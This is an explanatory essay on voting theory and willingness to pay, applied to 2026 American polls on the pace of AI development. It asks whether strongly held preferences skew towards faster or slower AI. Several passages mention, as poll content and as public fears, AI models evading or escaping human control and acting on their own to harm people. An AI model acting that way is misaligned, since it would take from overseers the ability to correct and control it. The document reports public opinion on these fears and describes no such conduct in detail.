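# Which way the intensity skew runs in public preferences over the pace of AI development

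## What does it mean for the intensity of preferences to be skewed?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies and laboratories build more capable AI. Governments can slow it with licensing rules, caps on computing power or an outright ban, and speed it up with subsidies and lighter regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a national poll of Americans in which 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

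Pollsters count each answer once, however strongly the respondent feels. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures driverless trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock and worries about his job. In a poll, his answer counts as much as that of someone who said "too fast" and then forgot about it. At the other end of the scale, a patient hoping that AI will find a cure in time counts no more than someone who would like a better chatbot.

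The intensity of a preference is how much a person cares about getting the pace they prefer. Economists measure intensity in a common unit by asking about willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to get a change. The fast side is everyone who wants AI development to go faster than it does now, and the slow side is everyone who wants it slower. WTP counts as positive for the fast side and negative for the slow side. Mean WTP is the average across the whole population.

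The mean willingness to pay (WTP) can differ from the median. If a few people would give up a great deal for faster AI development and everyone else cares only mildly, those few raise the mean without changing the median. An intensity skew is the direction in which strongly held preferences move the mean away from the median. It can run towards faster or slower development, and a headcount alone isn't enough to tell which.

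### Why a majority vote leaves intensity out

The pace of AI development can be placed on a single scale from a complete halt to full speed. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if they have one favourite pace and like other paces less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if all voters have single-peaked preferences on one scale, the favourite of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, beats every alternative in a straight majority vote.

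Vlek (2009) gives the short proof in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides. When an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourite pace, the middle voter's favourite beats any slower proposal. The middle voter prefers it, and so does every voter whose favourite is faster, because the slower proposal is further from what they want. Together, these voters make a majority. The same argument in reverse shows that the middle voter's favourite beats any faster proposal. With an even number of voters, the two middle favourites can tie, and a chair has to break the tie.

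Vlek points out that the shape of the curves does not affect the result of that argument. Majority rule therefore ignores intensity, in the sense that the winning pace does not depend on how steeply a voter's satisfaction falls away from the peak. If a voter who wants AI slowed a little comes to want it stopped tomorrow, whatever the consequences, they stay on the same side of the middle and the winning pace does not change.

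The theorem's conditions may not hold for AI. Some voters' preferences may have two peaks. A person might like a worldwide halt best, yet prefer full speed to moderate speed because they think a half-hearted American slowdown would only hand the lead to China. Black showed that with enough voters like that, there may be no proposal that beats all others. People also disagree about more than speed, for instance about who controls the systems and what they may do. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median result does not extend to contests over more than one dimension. For such contests they prove the weaker result that, under certain conditions, no rival can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite. (The match with the 64% in the poll is a coincidence.) Treating pace as one dimension is a simplification, though a natural one when pollsters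 ask about it as "too fast" or "too slow".

### The pace at which willingness to pay sums to zero

Economists apply a different standard to decisions that everyone has to share. The American economist Howard Bowen set it out in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (Bowen, 1943), five years before Black's theorem. The pace of AI resembles a public good, such as a park or an army, in that everyone lives with the same amount and cannot choose their own. For an ordinary good, sellers find total demand by adding up the quantities that buyers want at a given price. For a shared good, economists instead take a given quantity and add up what a little more would be worth to each person, as Bergstrom (2002) explains in a lecture on Bowen's diagram in *Allocation and Distribution*. The efficient quantity is the one at which this sum equals the cost of providing a little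 more.

Whatever a person would lose from faster AI, such as a job or some of their safety, already lowers their WTP and may push it below zero. There is no separate cost to add, so cost drops out of the rule, and the efficient pace is the one at which everyone's WTP for slightly more speed sums to zero. At any slower pace, the people who want more speed would pay more to get it than the others would pay to stop it, and at any faster pace the reverse is true. A change counts as efficient here if the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if no money changes hands.

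Bowen also asked when voters would choose the efficient amount. Suppose a town votes on the size of a park, with the cost divided equally among residents. Each resident wants the park to grow until one more acre is worth exactly their share of its cost. The vote settles on the median resident's preferred size, where the *median* value of one more acre equals one share. The efficient size is where the *mean* value equals one share, because the residents' values then add up to the acre's full cost. If values are symmetric around the middle, the mean and median are equal, and the town votes for the efficient size.

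In *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (1981, first published as an article in 1979), Bergstrom generalised this theorem and stressed how easily its conditions fail. Even if all voters have identical tastes and pay identical taxes, majority voting misses the efficient amount when incomes are skewed, because richer people can pay more for the same thing. Incomes usually are skewed, so mean and median willingness to pay can differ even if nobody feels unusually strongly. Bergstrom's remedy was to combine the vote with tax rates that depend on income and other observable traits, which makes the majority's choice efficient for some kinds of society. Voters pay no such tax on the pace of AI they support, so there is little reason to expect the median voter's preferred pace to be the efficient one.

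### The intense minority

Political theorists had also worried about this gap. Robert Dahl gave the problem its modern form in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). His crucial case is a minority that prefers its alternative "much more passionately than the majority prefers a contrary alternative" (quoted in Hill, 2022, *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*). According to Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Dahl thought an intense minority ought to be able to beat an indifferent majority, for both ethical and practical reasons, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. They add that he saw no realistic rule that would bring this about, partly because outsiders cannot observe how much anyone cares.

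*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a town of 21,000 voting on whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, and the other 11,000 would each pay $2 to prevent it. The park loses the vote, although building it would produce a net gain of $978,000. The median WTP is −$2 and the mean is about +$47.

Posner and Weyl propose to repair majority rule with quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The price of each further vote rises roughly in proportion to the number the buyer already has. If all voters see the same chance of swinging the result, someone who cares ten times as much will therefore buy ten times as many votes, and the final tally tracks total WTP. No country decides AI policy this way, but the scheme illustrates what the mean measures,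 which is how a referendum would turn out if people could give up something they value for more votes. Posner and Weyl mention an older method with a similar aim. The Spartan assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house assessed how loud the shouts were.

*Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), considers legislators who trade votes, conceding on issues they care little about to win on those they care about most. Trading changes the outcome only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority. If the majority feels at least as strongly, it wins with or without trades. On AI, the majority favors slowing down, so only strong feeling on the fast side could reverse the result. Strong feeling on the slow side could only make the total demand for slowing larger than the median voter's answer suggests.

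Casella and Sanchez studied how often a minority's stronger feelings outweigh the majority's in practice, using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 California ballot. These covered bilingual schooling, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. They recruited 647 Californians online, asked how each would vote, and had each divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. In one half of the sample, majority voting picked the side with more points on all four propositions. In the other half, it failed to do so only on immigration, where the vote was nearly tied at 129 to 125. They then pooled the data and simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing respondents at random. On average, majority voting achieved 89% of the possible gain over deciding by coin toss, and a simplified quadratic vote achieved 97%.

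Counting each person's preference equally did fairly well there, but the design ruled out extreme differences in intensity because every respondent had the same 100 points to allocate. When preferences are measured in dollars, one person can care a thousand times more than another, and the suspicion is that some people do care that much more about AI.

Vote-seeking politicians may respond to intensity even without a special voting rule. In Hill's model, two candidates compete for three voters, two of whom want a policy and one of whom opposes it. Voters choose partly at random, and those who care more about the issue are more likely to base their vote on it. If a candidate knows that the voter who opposes the policy has an intensity above 2 and the other two have the ordinary intensity of 1, the candidate gains more expected votes by siding with the opposed voter. *Probabilistic Voting and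 the Importance of Centrist Ideologies in Democratic Elections* (Enelow and Hinich, 1984) reached a related result for a scale of positions: if voters choose with some randomness, the best position for both candidates is a weighted mean of what voters want. The median is therefore the right forecast for a referendum, but it is less reliable for an election in which AI is one issue among many.

Whether people with intense preferences *ought* to prevail is a separate question. Kendall and Carey's *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) opens with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them hardly mind, but the fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted and cares enormously that they just sit and chat. It seems both fair and prudent to let him have his way. Yet Kendall and Carey refuse to conclude that strong preferences deserve to win because they are strong, and they complain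 that Dahl offers no ethical ground for the idea, only an appeal to stability. They also doubt that pollsters who ask whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure anything a political system could use. The direction of the skew is a factual matter that can be settled without taking a side in this dispute, but deciding what a government should do about it requires taking one.

### Extreme wishes and strong feelings

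Two quite different kinds of people can pull the mean away from the median, and a little algebra separates them. Let person *i* have an ideal pace p_i, and suppose that at an actual pace p this person suffers a loss of

k_i(p − p_i)²/2.

The number k_i is the intensity. If it doubles, every departure from the ideal hurts twice as much. Differentiating the loss gives the person's WTP for slightly more speed, k_i(p_i − p), which is positive when their ideal is faster than the actual pace and negative when it is slower. Setting the sum of these terms to zero and solving for p gives the efficient pace:

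p* = Σk_i p_i / Σk_i.

The average of everyone's ideal pace, weighted by how much they care, equals the plain average plus a correction. The correction is the covariance of k_i (how much person i cares) and p_i (that person's ideal pace), divided by the average k_i. Extreme ideals can pull the plain average away from the median. The correction shifts the weighted average away from the plain average when people on one side care more.

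An example with three voters shows both effects. Suppose their ideal paces are 10, 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 (a halt) to 100 (full speed). The median is 40 however strongly each voter feels. If all three care equally, the efficient pace is 36.7, which is below the median because the slow voter is further from it than the fast voter is. If the slow voter wanted a complete halt, the efficient pace would fall to 33.3. With the original ideals, it rises to 48.3 if the fast voter cares four times as much as each of the others, and drops to 23.3 if the slow voter does instead.

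A single dollar figure mixes two effects: how far a person's preferred pace is from the current one, and how quickly their willingness to pay (WTP) rises with that distance, which is k. Suppose the current pace is 60. A moderately concerned person who wants a pace of 10 and has a k of 1 would pay 50 units for each small step down. A very concerned person who wants a pace of 50 and has a k of 5 would pay the same, so the two contribute equally to mean WTP at the current pace. But once the pace has fallen to 50, the second person is satisfied, while the first would still pay 40 for each further step. Mean WTP at today's pace therefore gives the direction of the efficient change, but only part of the information needed to determine its size.

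The formula also depends on the squared loss. *Ideology as Opinion* (McMurray, 2011) notes that total satisfaction peaks at the mean of the ideals if losses are squared, but at the median if losses grow in proportion to distance from the ideal. With proportional losses and unequal intensities, the efficient pace becomes a weighted median, so stronger feelings give a voter more influence but a more extreme ideal does not. Among the three voters above, the fast voter with four times the intensity holds more than half the total weight, and the efficient pace jumps to 60. It is hard to say which loss shape suits AI. Someone who believes that development beyond a certain speed will kill everyone has a loss that rises abruptly at that speed, which neither shape describes.

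### Two tests that are easy to confuse

Intense preferences could favour faster AI in two senses. In the first, mean willingness to pay (WTP) for a faster pace is above zero, so people taken together would pay to speed AI up. In the second, mean WTP is above the median voter's WTP, so the skew runs towards fast. If the median voter is content with the current pace, median WTP is zero and the two senses must agree. If the median voter wants AI slowed, median WTP is negative, and the mean can fall between it and zero. Preferences are then skewed towards fast, but the population would still, on balance, pay for slower AI.

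To illustrate the thresholds with shares modelled on the poll, suppose 8% of people have a WTP of +v for slightly more speed and 28% have a WTP of zero. The 28% combines the 27% who answered "about right" with the one point left over. The remaining 64% want less speed. The poll doesn't report how strong their preferences are, so this example assumes that 44% of people are mild, with a WTP of −1, and 20% are intense, with a WTP of −a, where a is more than 1. The unit is the amount each person in the mild group would pay.

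The median WTP is −1 for every value of a and v. The mean is

−0.2a − 0.44 + 0.08v.

It falls below the median, so that the skew runs towards slow, only if a exceeds 2.8 + 0.4v. If the fast side is as mild as the ordinary slow side (v = 1), an intensity of 3.2 in the strong slow group is enough. That figure rises to 6.8 when v is 10 and to 42.8 when v is 100. For the mean to rise above zero, v has to exceed 2.5a + 5.5. Some values of mean WTP:

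| | v = 1 | v = 10 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | −0.56 | +0.16 | +7.36 |
| a = 5 | −1.36 | −0.64 | +6.56 |
| a = 20 | −4.36 | −3.64 | +3.56 |
| a = 100 | −20.36 | −19.64 | −12.44 |

Entries below −1 show a skew towards slow. Entries above zero mean that the population as a whole favours more speed. The entry for a = 5 and v = 10 is between −1 and zero. In that case, the fast side's intensity pulls the mean above the median, but the total still favours slowing down.

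The gap is always 12.5 units of v wide, because each unit of v adds only 0.08 to the mean. That is a wide gap when the stakes are small, but it hardly matters when they are large. When a is 100, the skew turns towards fast at a v of 243 and the total turns positive at 255.5, so the two tests almost always give the same result. That result then depends mainly on the tails. The intense slow group is two and a half times as large as the fast side, so each person on the fast side must care about two and a half times as much to offset it.

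In the top row of the table, where a is 1, everyone in the slow majority feels equally strongly, and the mean lies above the median in every column. This would be true even if the fast side did not care at all, because the people with a WTP of zero are enough to raise the mean from −1 to −0.64. A mean above the median is therefore weak evidence that the fast side feels strongly, since it can arise simply because the majority is uniform and some people disagree with it. The spread of feeling within the slow majority matters as much as the size of the fast side or how strongly it feels.

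For a given v, the condition depends on how strongly the average member of the slow side feels compared with the median voter, not on the invented split of the majority into 20% and 44%. The mean falls below the median when that ratio exceeds about 1.7 if v is 1, about 2.8 if v is 10, and about 14 if v is 100. The lowest threshold is not demanding. If everyone on the slow side is ranked from most to least intense, the median voter comes after 50 of the 64 percentage points, among the mildest quarter of that side. The average slow-side member therefore probably cares more than the median voter, and a long tail of very intense people would widen the difference.

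However, a small tail has to be very intense to pull the mean below the median. If the strong slow group shrinks from 20% of the population to 1%, with the other 63% at −1, that 1% needs an intensity above 37 + 8v. This is 45 when v is 1 and 837 when v is 100.

### Who might be in the tails

Several groups could plausibly care far more than the median voter. On the slow side, people who expect advanced AI to escape human control and cause a catastrophe may think their own life and everyone else's is at stake. Workers who expect AI to replace them, like Theusch, stand to lose a large part of their income. People who live near the data centres that power AI may object to a particular building as much as to the technology. Concern about the first two dangers is widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise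 protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but that doesn't show how many of them would give up much for it.

On the fast side, people with a terminal illness might pay almost anything for a treatment that arrives a year sooner. Life-extension advocates hope AI will help medicine slow or reverse ageing, and for them every year of delay may mean more deaths, perhaps including their own. The fortunes of investors in AI companies depend on continued progress. Developers have salaries and shares at stake, and often feel a sense of mission. Ordinary users may each want better tools only a little, but there are many of them.

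Belonging to one of these groups does not determine which side a person takes. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Those leaders are developers and, in most cases, investors too.

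## What pace of AI development does the median voter want?

The median American wants AI developed more slowly than it is now. In 2026, clear majorities answered "too fast" in national polls on the pace of AI development, so the median respondent did too. It is harder to tell how much slower that person wants AI to go, because the usual question offers only three answers.

### The headcount

The most trustworthy polls draw respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, instead of relying on volunteers. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from such a panel on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, well above the 50% needed for this to be the median voter's view.

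*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger random-sample survey, in which the Pew Research Center interviewed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February. In that survey, 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace is about right, 2% said it is advancing too slowly, and 16% chose "not sure". Those who said "too quickly" would still be a majority even if everyone who was unsure wanted faster development.

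Both surveys cover all adults, some of whom never vote. Fox News (2026) reported a poll of 1,005 registered voters, picked at random from a national voter file and interviewed on 23–26 January. Six in ten said the use of AI in the United States is moving too quickly, and 6% said too slowly. The question was about use, so someone tired of customer service chatbots could answer "too quickly" without any view on what AI laboratories should build.

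The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens from YouGov's volunteer panel about the pace of AI development and found almost the same majority, 65%. A similar question three weeks earlier had produced 71%, according to YouGov's newsletter *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026). Differences of a few points between these polls therefore mean little, and the polls show no clear trend over the year.

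| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | use of AI in the US | 60% | 30% | 6% | – |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | AI advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | AI advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC poll) | 24–28 September | AI developing in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

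(The first two Fox figures are rounded to the nearest ten.)

None of the sponsors has an obvious stake in the answer. Pew takes no policy positions. Fox has a conservative audience, but it hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls jointly. News organisations like striking headlines such as "most Americans think AI is too fast", but each of their figures is within three points of Pew's.

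It is less clear what people have in mind when they answer. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Hardly anyone named AI agents. Many respondents may be judging how fast AI has appeared in their search results and their children's homework rather than how fast companies are building more capable systems.

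People who say AI is advancing "too fast" also aren't necessarily against it. In the same Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Since 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, at least 23% of adults must want it slower without expecting it to do society more harm than good. If the people who expect harm also want the most slowing, which seems likely, the median voter is in this second group and expects mixed or even good results from AI but would still like it to arrive more gradually. About half of adults use chatbots, so many people are using a technology they think is moving too fast.

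Republicans are more evenly split than Democrats, so the median Republican is less clearly on the slow side. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and the margin of error for one party's supporters is wider than for the full sample. The Economist/YouGov poll in June found a gap of just five points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans on the slow side. The 12-point difference between the two polls' Republican figures is probably too large to be sampling error alone. Republican opinion may have moved over the summer, or the two panels may attract different Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has argued against slowing down, which would fit a shift in opinion but doesn't establish one.

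### How big is the fast side?

The share saying "too fast" is about the same in every poll, but the share saying "too slow" ranges from 1% to 8%. That variation matters more for the skew than any change in the majority.

Suppose that people who answer "about right" or "not sure" have a WTP of zero. With 64% on the slow side and 8% on the fast side, mean WTP for more speed is positive only if the average person on the fast side cares more than 8 times as much as the average person on the slow side. The threshold is about 32 times with Pew's 63% against 2%, and 65 times with YouGov's 65% against 1%. The YouGov figure is imprecise, because 1% of the sample is about 16 people and rounding alone could put the threshold anywhere between about 43 and 130.

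Part of the variation seems to come from how pollsters treat people without an opinion. In polls that recorded 12% to 16% of respondents as unsure, 1% or 2% said "too slow" and around 20% said "about right". In polls where nearly everyone gave one of the three main answers, 6% or 8% said "too slow" and 27% to 30% said "about right". The "too fast" share barely differed. People with no firm view apparently tend to choose "too slow" or "about right" when they can't or don't say that they are unsure. If so, some of the 8% who said "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll hold that view weakly, and the share of adults who firmly want faster development is nearer to 2%.

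The fast side looks far bigger in other questions. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 23% of people chose companies developing AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if they make mistakes along the way, over companies taking their time to get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs. *AI Toplines* (2026) includes several similar choices, which the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger oversight, put to 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The table sets some of these questions beside one that Fox News asked in December 2025, whose results *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in round numbers.

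| Faster or freer option | Alternative | Chose faster or freer | Chose alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | 20% | 80% | Balara |
| Help American companies develop AI quickly, with no new review requirements | More active government review before release | 19% | 69% | AI Policy Institute |
| Rely mostly on companies to test their own models | Formal review before wide release | 20% | 68% | AI Policy Institute |
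| Let companies choose whether to submit models for testing | Require them to submit models | 22% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| No regulation of AI systems | Mandatory safety and security standards | 8% | 78% | AI Policy Institute |

These questions have no "about right" answer, so people content with today's quick pace have to pick a side. They could reasonably choose "develop quickly" or "let companies test their own models", so we can't conclude that a fifth of Americans want AI to go faster. Only the three-way question identifies the people who want AI to develop faster than it does now.

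In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults thought the pace was about right or too slow. If all of them thought speed was worth some risk, about 35% should choose rapid development in the forced-choice polls, but only 20% to 23% do. The comparison is loose because the polls surveyed different people in different months, but it suggests that a good part of the "about right" group would choose caution over speed if forced to pick.

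The wording of these options also influences the answers. Few people will pick "mistakes" over "getting it right", and a voter could want companies to test thoroughly and still move quickly.

### When China is the price of going slowly

The median voter does not place competition with China among the top priorities for AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, as Ortutay and Sanders describe it, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to consider this competition in its approach to AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The most common argument in Washington against slowing down is that China would pull ahead, and Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason.

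Competition with China doesn't appear to persuade many people to favor speed, either. In the Fox poll, 20% chose rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", no more than the 23% who chose quick breakthroughs in the Axios Harris poll, which didn't mention China. Gallup found less support for speed in a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project. In it, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Project is a think tank concerned mainly with America's technological rivalry with China, so it had little reason to want this result.

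Respondents who worry about foreign rivals often seem to prefer restricting those rivals' progress to developing AI faster than them. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Sixty-four percent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Both answers are compatible with slower development at home, at least if the limits work.

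The argument has more force when the wording describes a rival that ignores the rules. One question in the same survey paired a proposal for shared international safety standards with the opponents' case, including that adversaries "like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it (49% to 33% among Republicans), while 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release. Some of that 16-point gap must come from the policy itself, since the question also mentioned giving foreign governments influence over American companies. Still, this is the best sign in these polls that the median voter's wish for restraint depends partly on whether others are restrained too.

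The Fox question doesn't settle that point. As Balara describes it, respondents choose between keeping the country ahead and managing risks, but they aren't told that being careful would mean losing the lead. A voter may well believe that the United States can do both. If it can't, the median preferred pace could be faster than the polls imply.

### Slower, but not a halt

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a September 2026 poll whose main finding is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The median voter evidently takes that danger seriously but does not ask for a halt.

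The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives more detail because it tested three policies against one another in pairs. The first was no regulation, with users of AI models bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. The second was mandatory standards requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The third was a limited ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than those that exist, until research had proved such systems safe. People could keep using existing AI.

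Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Republicans and Democrats ranked the three options in the same order, but Democrats favored the ban over no regulation by a wider margin (73% to 11%) than Republicans did (56% to 24%).

Duncan Black's theorem predicts that one option will beat each of the others head to head if voters have single-peaked preferences, here with standards in the middle of the scale. On that assumption, the 21% who prefer the ban to standards like the ban best, and the 8% who prefer no regulation to standards like no regulation best. The remaining 71%, the middle group, either put standards first or are unsure. The 63% who prefer the ban to no regulation must then be that 21% plus 42% from the middle group. No regulation gets its 8% plus 9% from the middle group,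 and about 20% can't decide. People in the middle group who have a view would therefore rather stop building stronger AI than leave it unregulated, by more than four to one.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own report on the survey, argues that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the unregulated alternative. The questions on local data centres support that reading. A ban on building them won by 57% to 21% against data centres with no AI-specific rules, but lost by 38% to 47% against data centres with safety rules and worker protections. Support for the ban on more powerful AI depended even more on the alternative, falling from 63% to 21%.

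A poll that asks about a halt separately from other policies will therefore make it look more popular than it is as a first choice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third must have supported both policies. We would need to know which policy those respondents preferred to apply the median voter theorem.

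The AI Policy Institute's interest in the result is also a reason for some caution. Its description of standards mentions bioweapons and loss of control, so choosing against standards feels like choosing against protection from both. This wording favors standards in both comparisons that include them, so the poll probably understates support for a ban, which lost to standards 66% to 21%, and for no regulation, which lost 78% to 8%. The order of the questions matters too, because respondents answered many questions about safety testing, cyberattacks and off switches before reaching the three pairs. In one of these earlier questions, 84% agreed with a statement that combined a factual claim, that there "is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", with a policy, that Congress should address it.

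The institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several questions in the survey did include the critics' case, but these three pairs did not. Respondents weren't told that standards might slow medical research or that a ban might eliminate jobs. They were also volunteers from online panels. The margins of 45 points or more make the broad ordering robust to these problems, but not the exact percentages.

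Even without bias, support for mandatory standards would not show what pace voters want. AI might develop as fast as before if companies could meet the standards cheaply, or nearly stop if the tests were demanding. The paired choices show that a halt is not most voters' first choice, and the pace polls show that most want development to be slower than it is now. The median voter therefore wants a pace somewhere between a halt and today's, and these polls do not narrow it down much further.

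Even that scale may not capture what some voters want. In the same June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, that limits how capable AI may become, not how quickly it develops. A person could accept rapid progress up to that limit and want a complete stop there. Such a voter might answer "too fast" today because AI seems close to the limit, but be content with the same speed if researchers found a reliable method of control. If much of the public's demand for slowness is conditional in this way, as it may be, the median preferred pace would rise as safety improved.

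### Outside the United States

International surveys have mostly measured hopes and fears about AI, which are only a rough guide to preferences over pace. They suggest that Americans are unusually wary. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 39% in the United States and about as low in Canada and the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and in countries such as China and India its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, which probably makes those countries look keener on AI than they are.

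*How People Around the World View AI*, Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, found a similar spread. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. In the typical country, about a third were mainly concerned, and the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

The median person in much of Asia may thus be closer to "about right" than the median American, and the median person in China may perhaps want faster development. But people who view AI favourably do not necessarily want it to advance faster. Far more Americans say AI is advancing too quickly than expect it to harm society, and the same could be true in South Korea or Indonesia. If the median differs between countries, the direction of the intensity skew can differ too, because it is measured relative to the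 local median. For example, an American patient who badly wants faster AI would pull away from the US median, while a Chinese patient who wants it equally badly for the same reason might only reinforce the median in China.

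## Which side holds its view more strongly, and why?

People wary of AI are more likely than people who welcome it to choose the strongest answer on a survey scale. There are also more of them, which accounts for most of the difference between the shares choosing each end of the scale.

### The ends of the scale

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed a random-sample panel of American adults in February–March and again in June–July. In the summer, 44% of 1,320 people strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 5% strongly supported them, compared with 31% and 7% in the spring. Also in the summer, 21% expected AI to have a very negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 8% expected a very positive one, almost the same as in the spring.

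Opponents of a local data centre were twice as likely as supporters to hold their view strongly. Of those opposed, 72% chose "strongly", compared with 36% of those in support. The ratio of 44% strongly opposed to 5% strongly in support is much larger, nearly nine to one, because it also reflects the size of each side. Including milder answers, 61% opposed a local data centre and 14% supported one, so opponents were more than four times as numerous.

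Other surveys allow the same calculation. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters to choose one of four descriptions of AI, and 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly warned against stopping states from regulating AI. The options aren't exact opposites, since a person can expect great things from AI without finding it exciting. A 2023 YouGov question, collected by the research group AI Impacts, is more directly about the pace of AI. It found that 30% strongly supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 26% somewhat supported it, while 13% somewhat opposed it and 7% strongly opposed it.

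| Question | Strongest unfavourable answer | As a share of that side | Strongest favourable answer | As a share of that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre, summer 2026 (Annenberg) | 44% | 72% | 5% | 36% |
| Local data centre, spring 2026 (Annenberg) | 31% | 63% | 7% | 33% |
| Effect on the US, summer 2026 (Annenberg) | 21% | 54% | 8% | 44% |
| View of AI, January 2026 (Toscano and Stone) | 36% | 51% | 8% | 28% |
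| Six-month pause, 2023 (AI Impacts) | 30% | 54% | 7% | 35% |

(The shares of each side are calculated from rounded percentages. Supporting a pause counts as unfavourable.)

In every row, people on the unfavourable side are about 1.2 to 2 times as likely to choose their strongest answer as people on the other side. If strong answers reflect the same amount of feeling on both sides, and mild answers do too, the average person on the unfavourable side cares at most twice as much as the average person on the other. This difference is modest, but it favours the slow side. For mean WTP to be positive on AP-NORC's figures, the average person on the fast side would have to care more than eight times as much as the average person on the slow side.

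Frequent users of AI are more evenly divided. Among people who had used it many times or almost every day in the month before the summer interviews, 16% expected a very positive effect on the country and 13% a very negative one. That three-point gap is well within sampling error for a group of 483 people, and in the spring more frequent users had expected a very negative effect (16%) than a very positive one (11%). Using AI may make people more favorable to it, or those who already like it may use it more.

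Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), support for government regulation that slows AI development averaged 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.84, and support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66. Both averages are less than one point above the neutral answer of 4.

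Answers on slowing AI were typically about two steps from the midpoint, out of a possible three (a root mean square calculated from the mean and standard deviation). With that much spread, the average could be so close to neutral only if a fair number of people disagreed, some of them firmly. Some people also seem to agree with whatever statement they read. When the researchers reversed the statement, so that agreeing meant opposing such regulation, the average was 3.40 rather than the 3.10 that perfectly consistent answers would have given. The true lean towards slowing is therefore probably a little smaller than 0.9.

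Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, interpret the same survey as showing support for slowing development without stopping it completely. The 2026 polls place the median voter in the same position, although the proposed bans on smarter-than-human AI had almost as much support as slowing development.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

A strong answer is poor evidence of a strong preference if the same person answers differently a few months later. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was no help.

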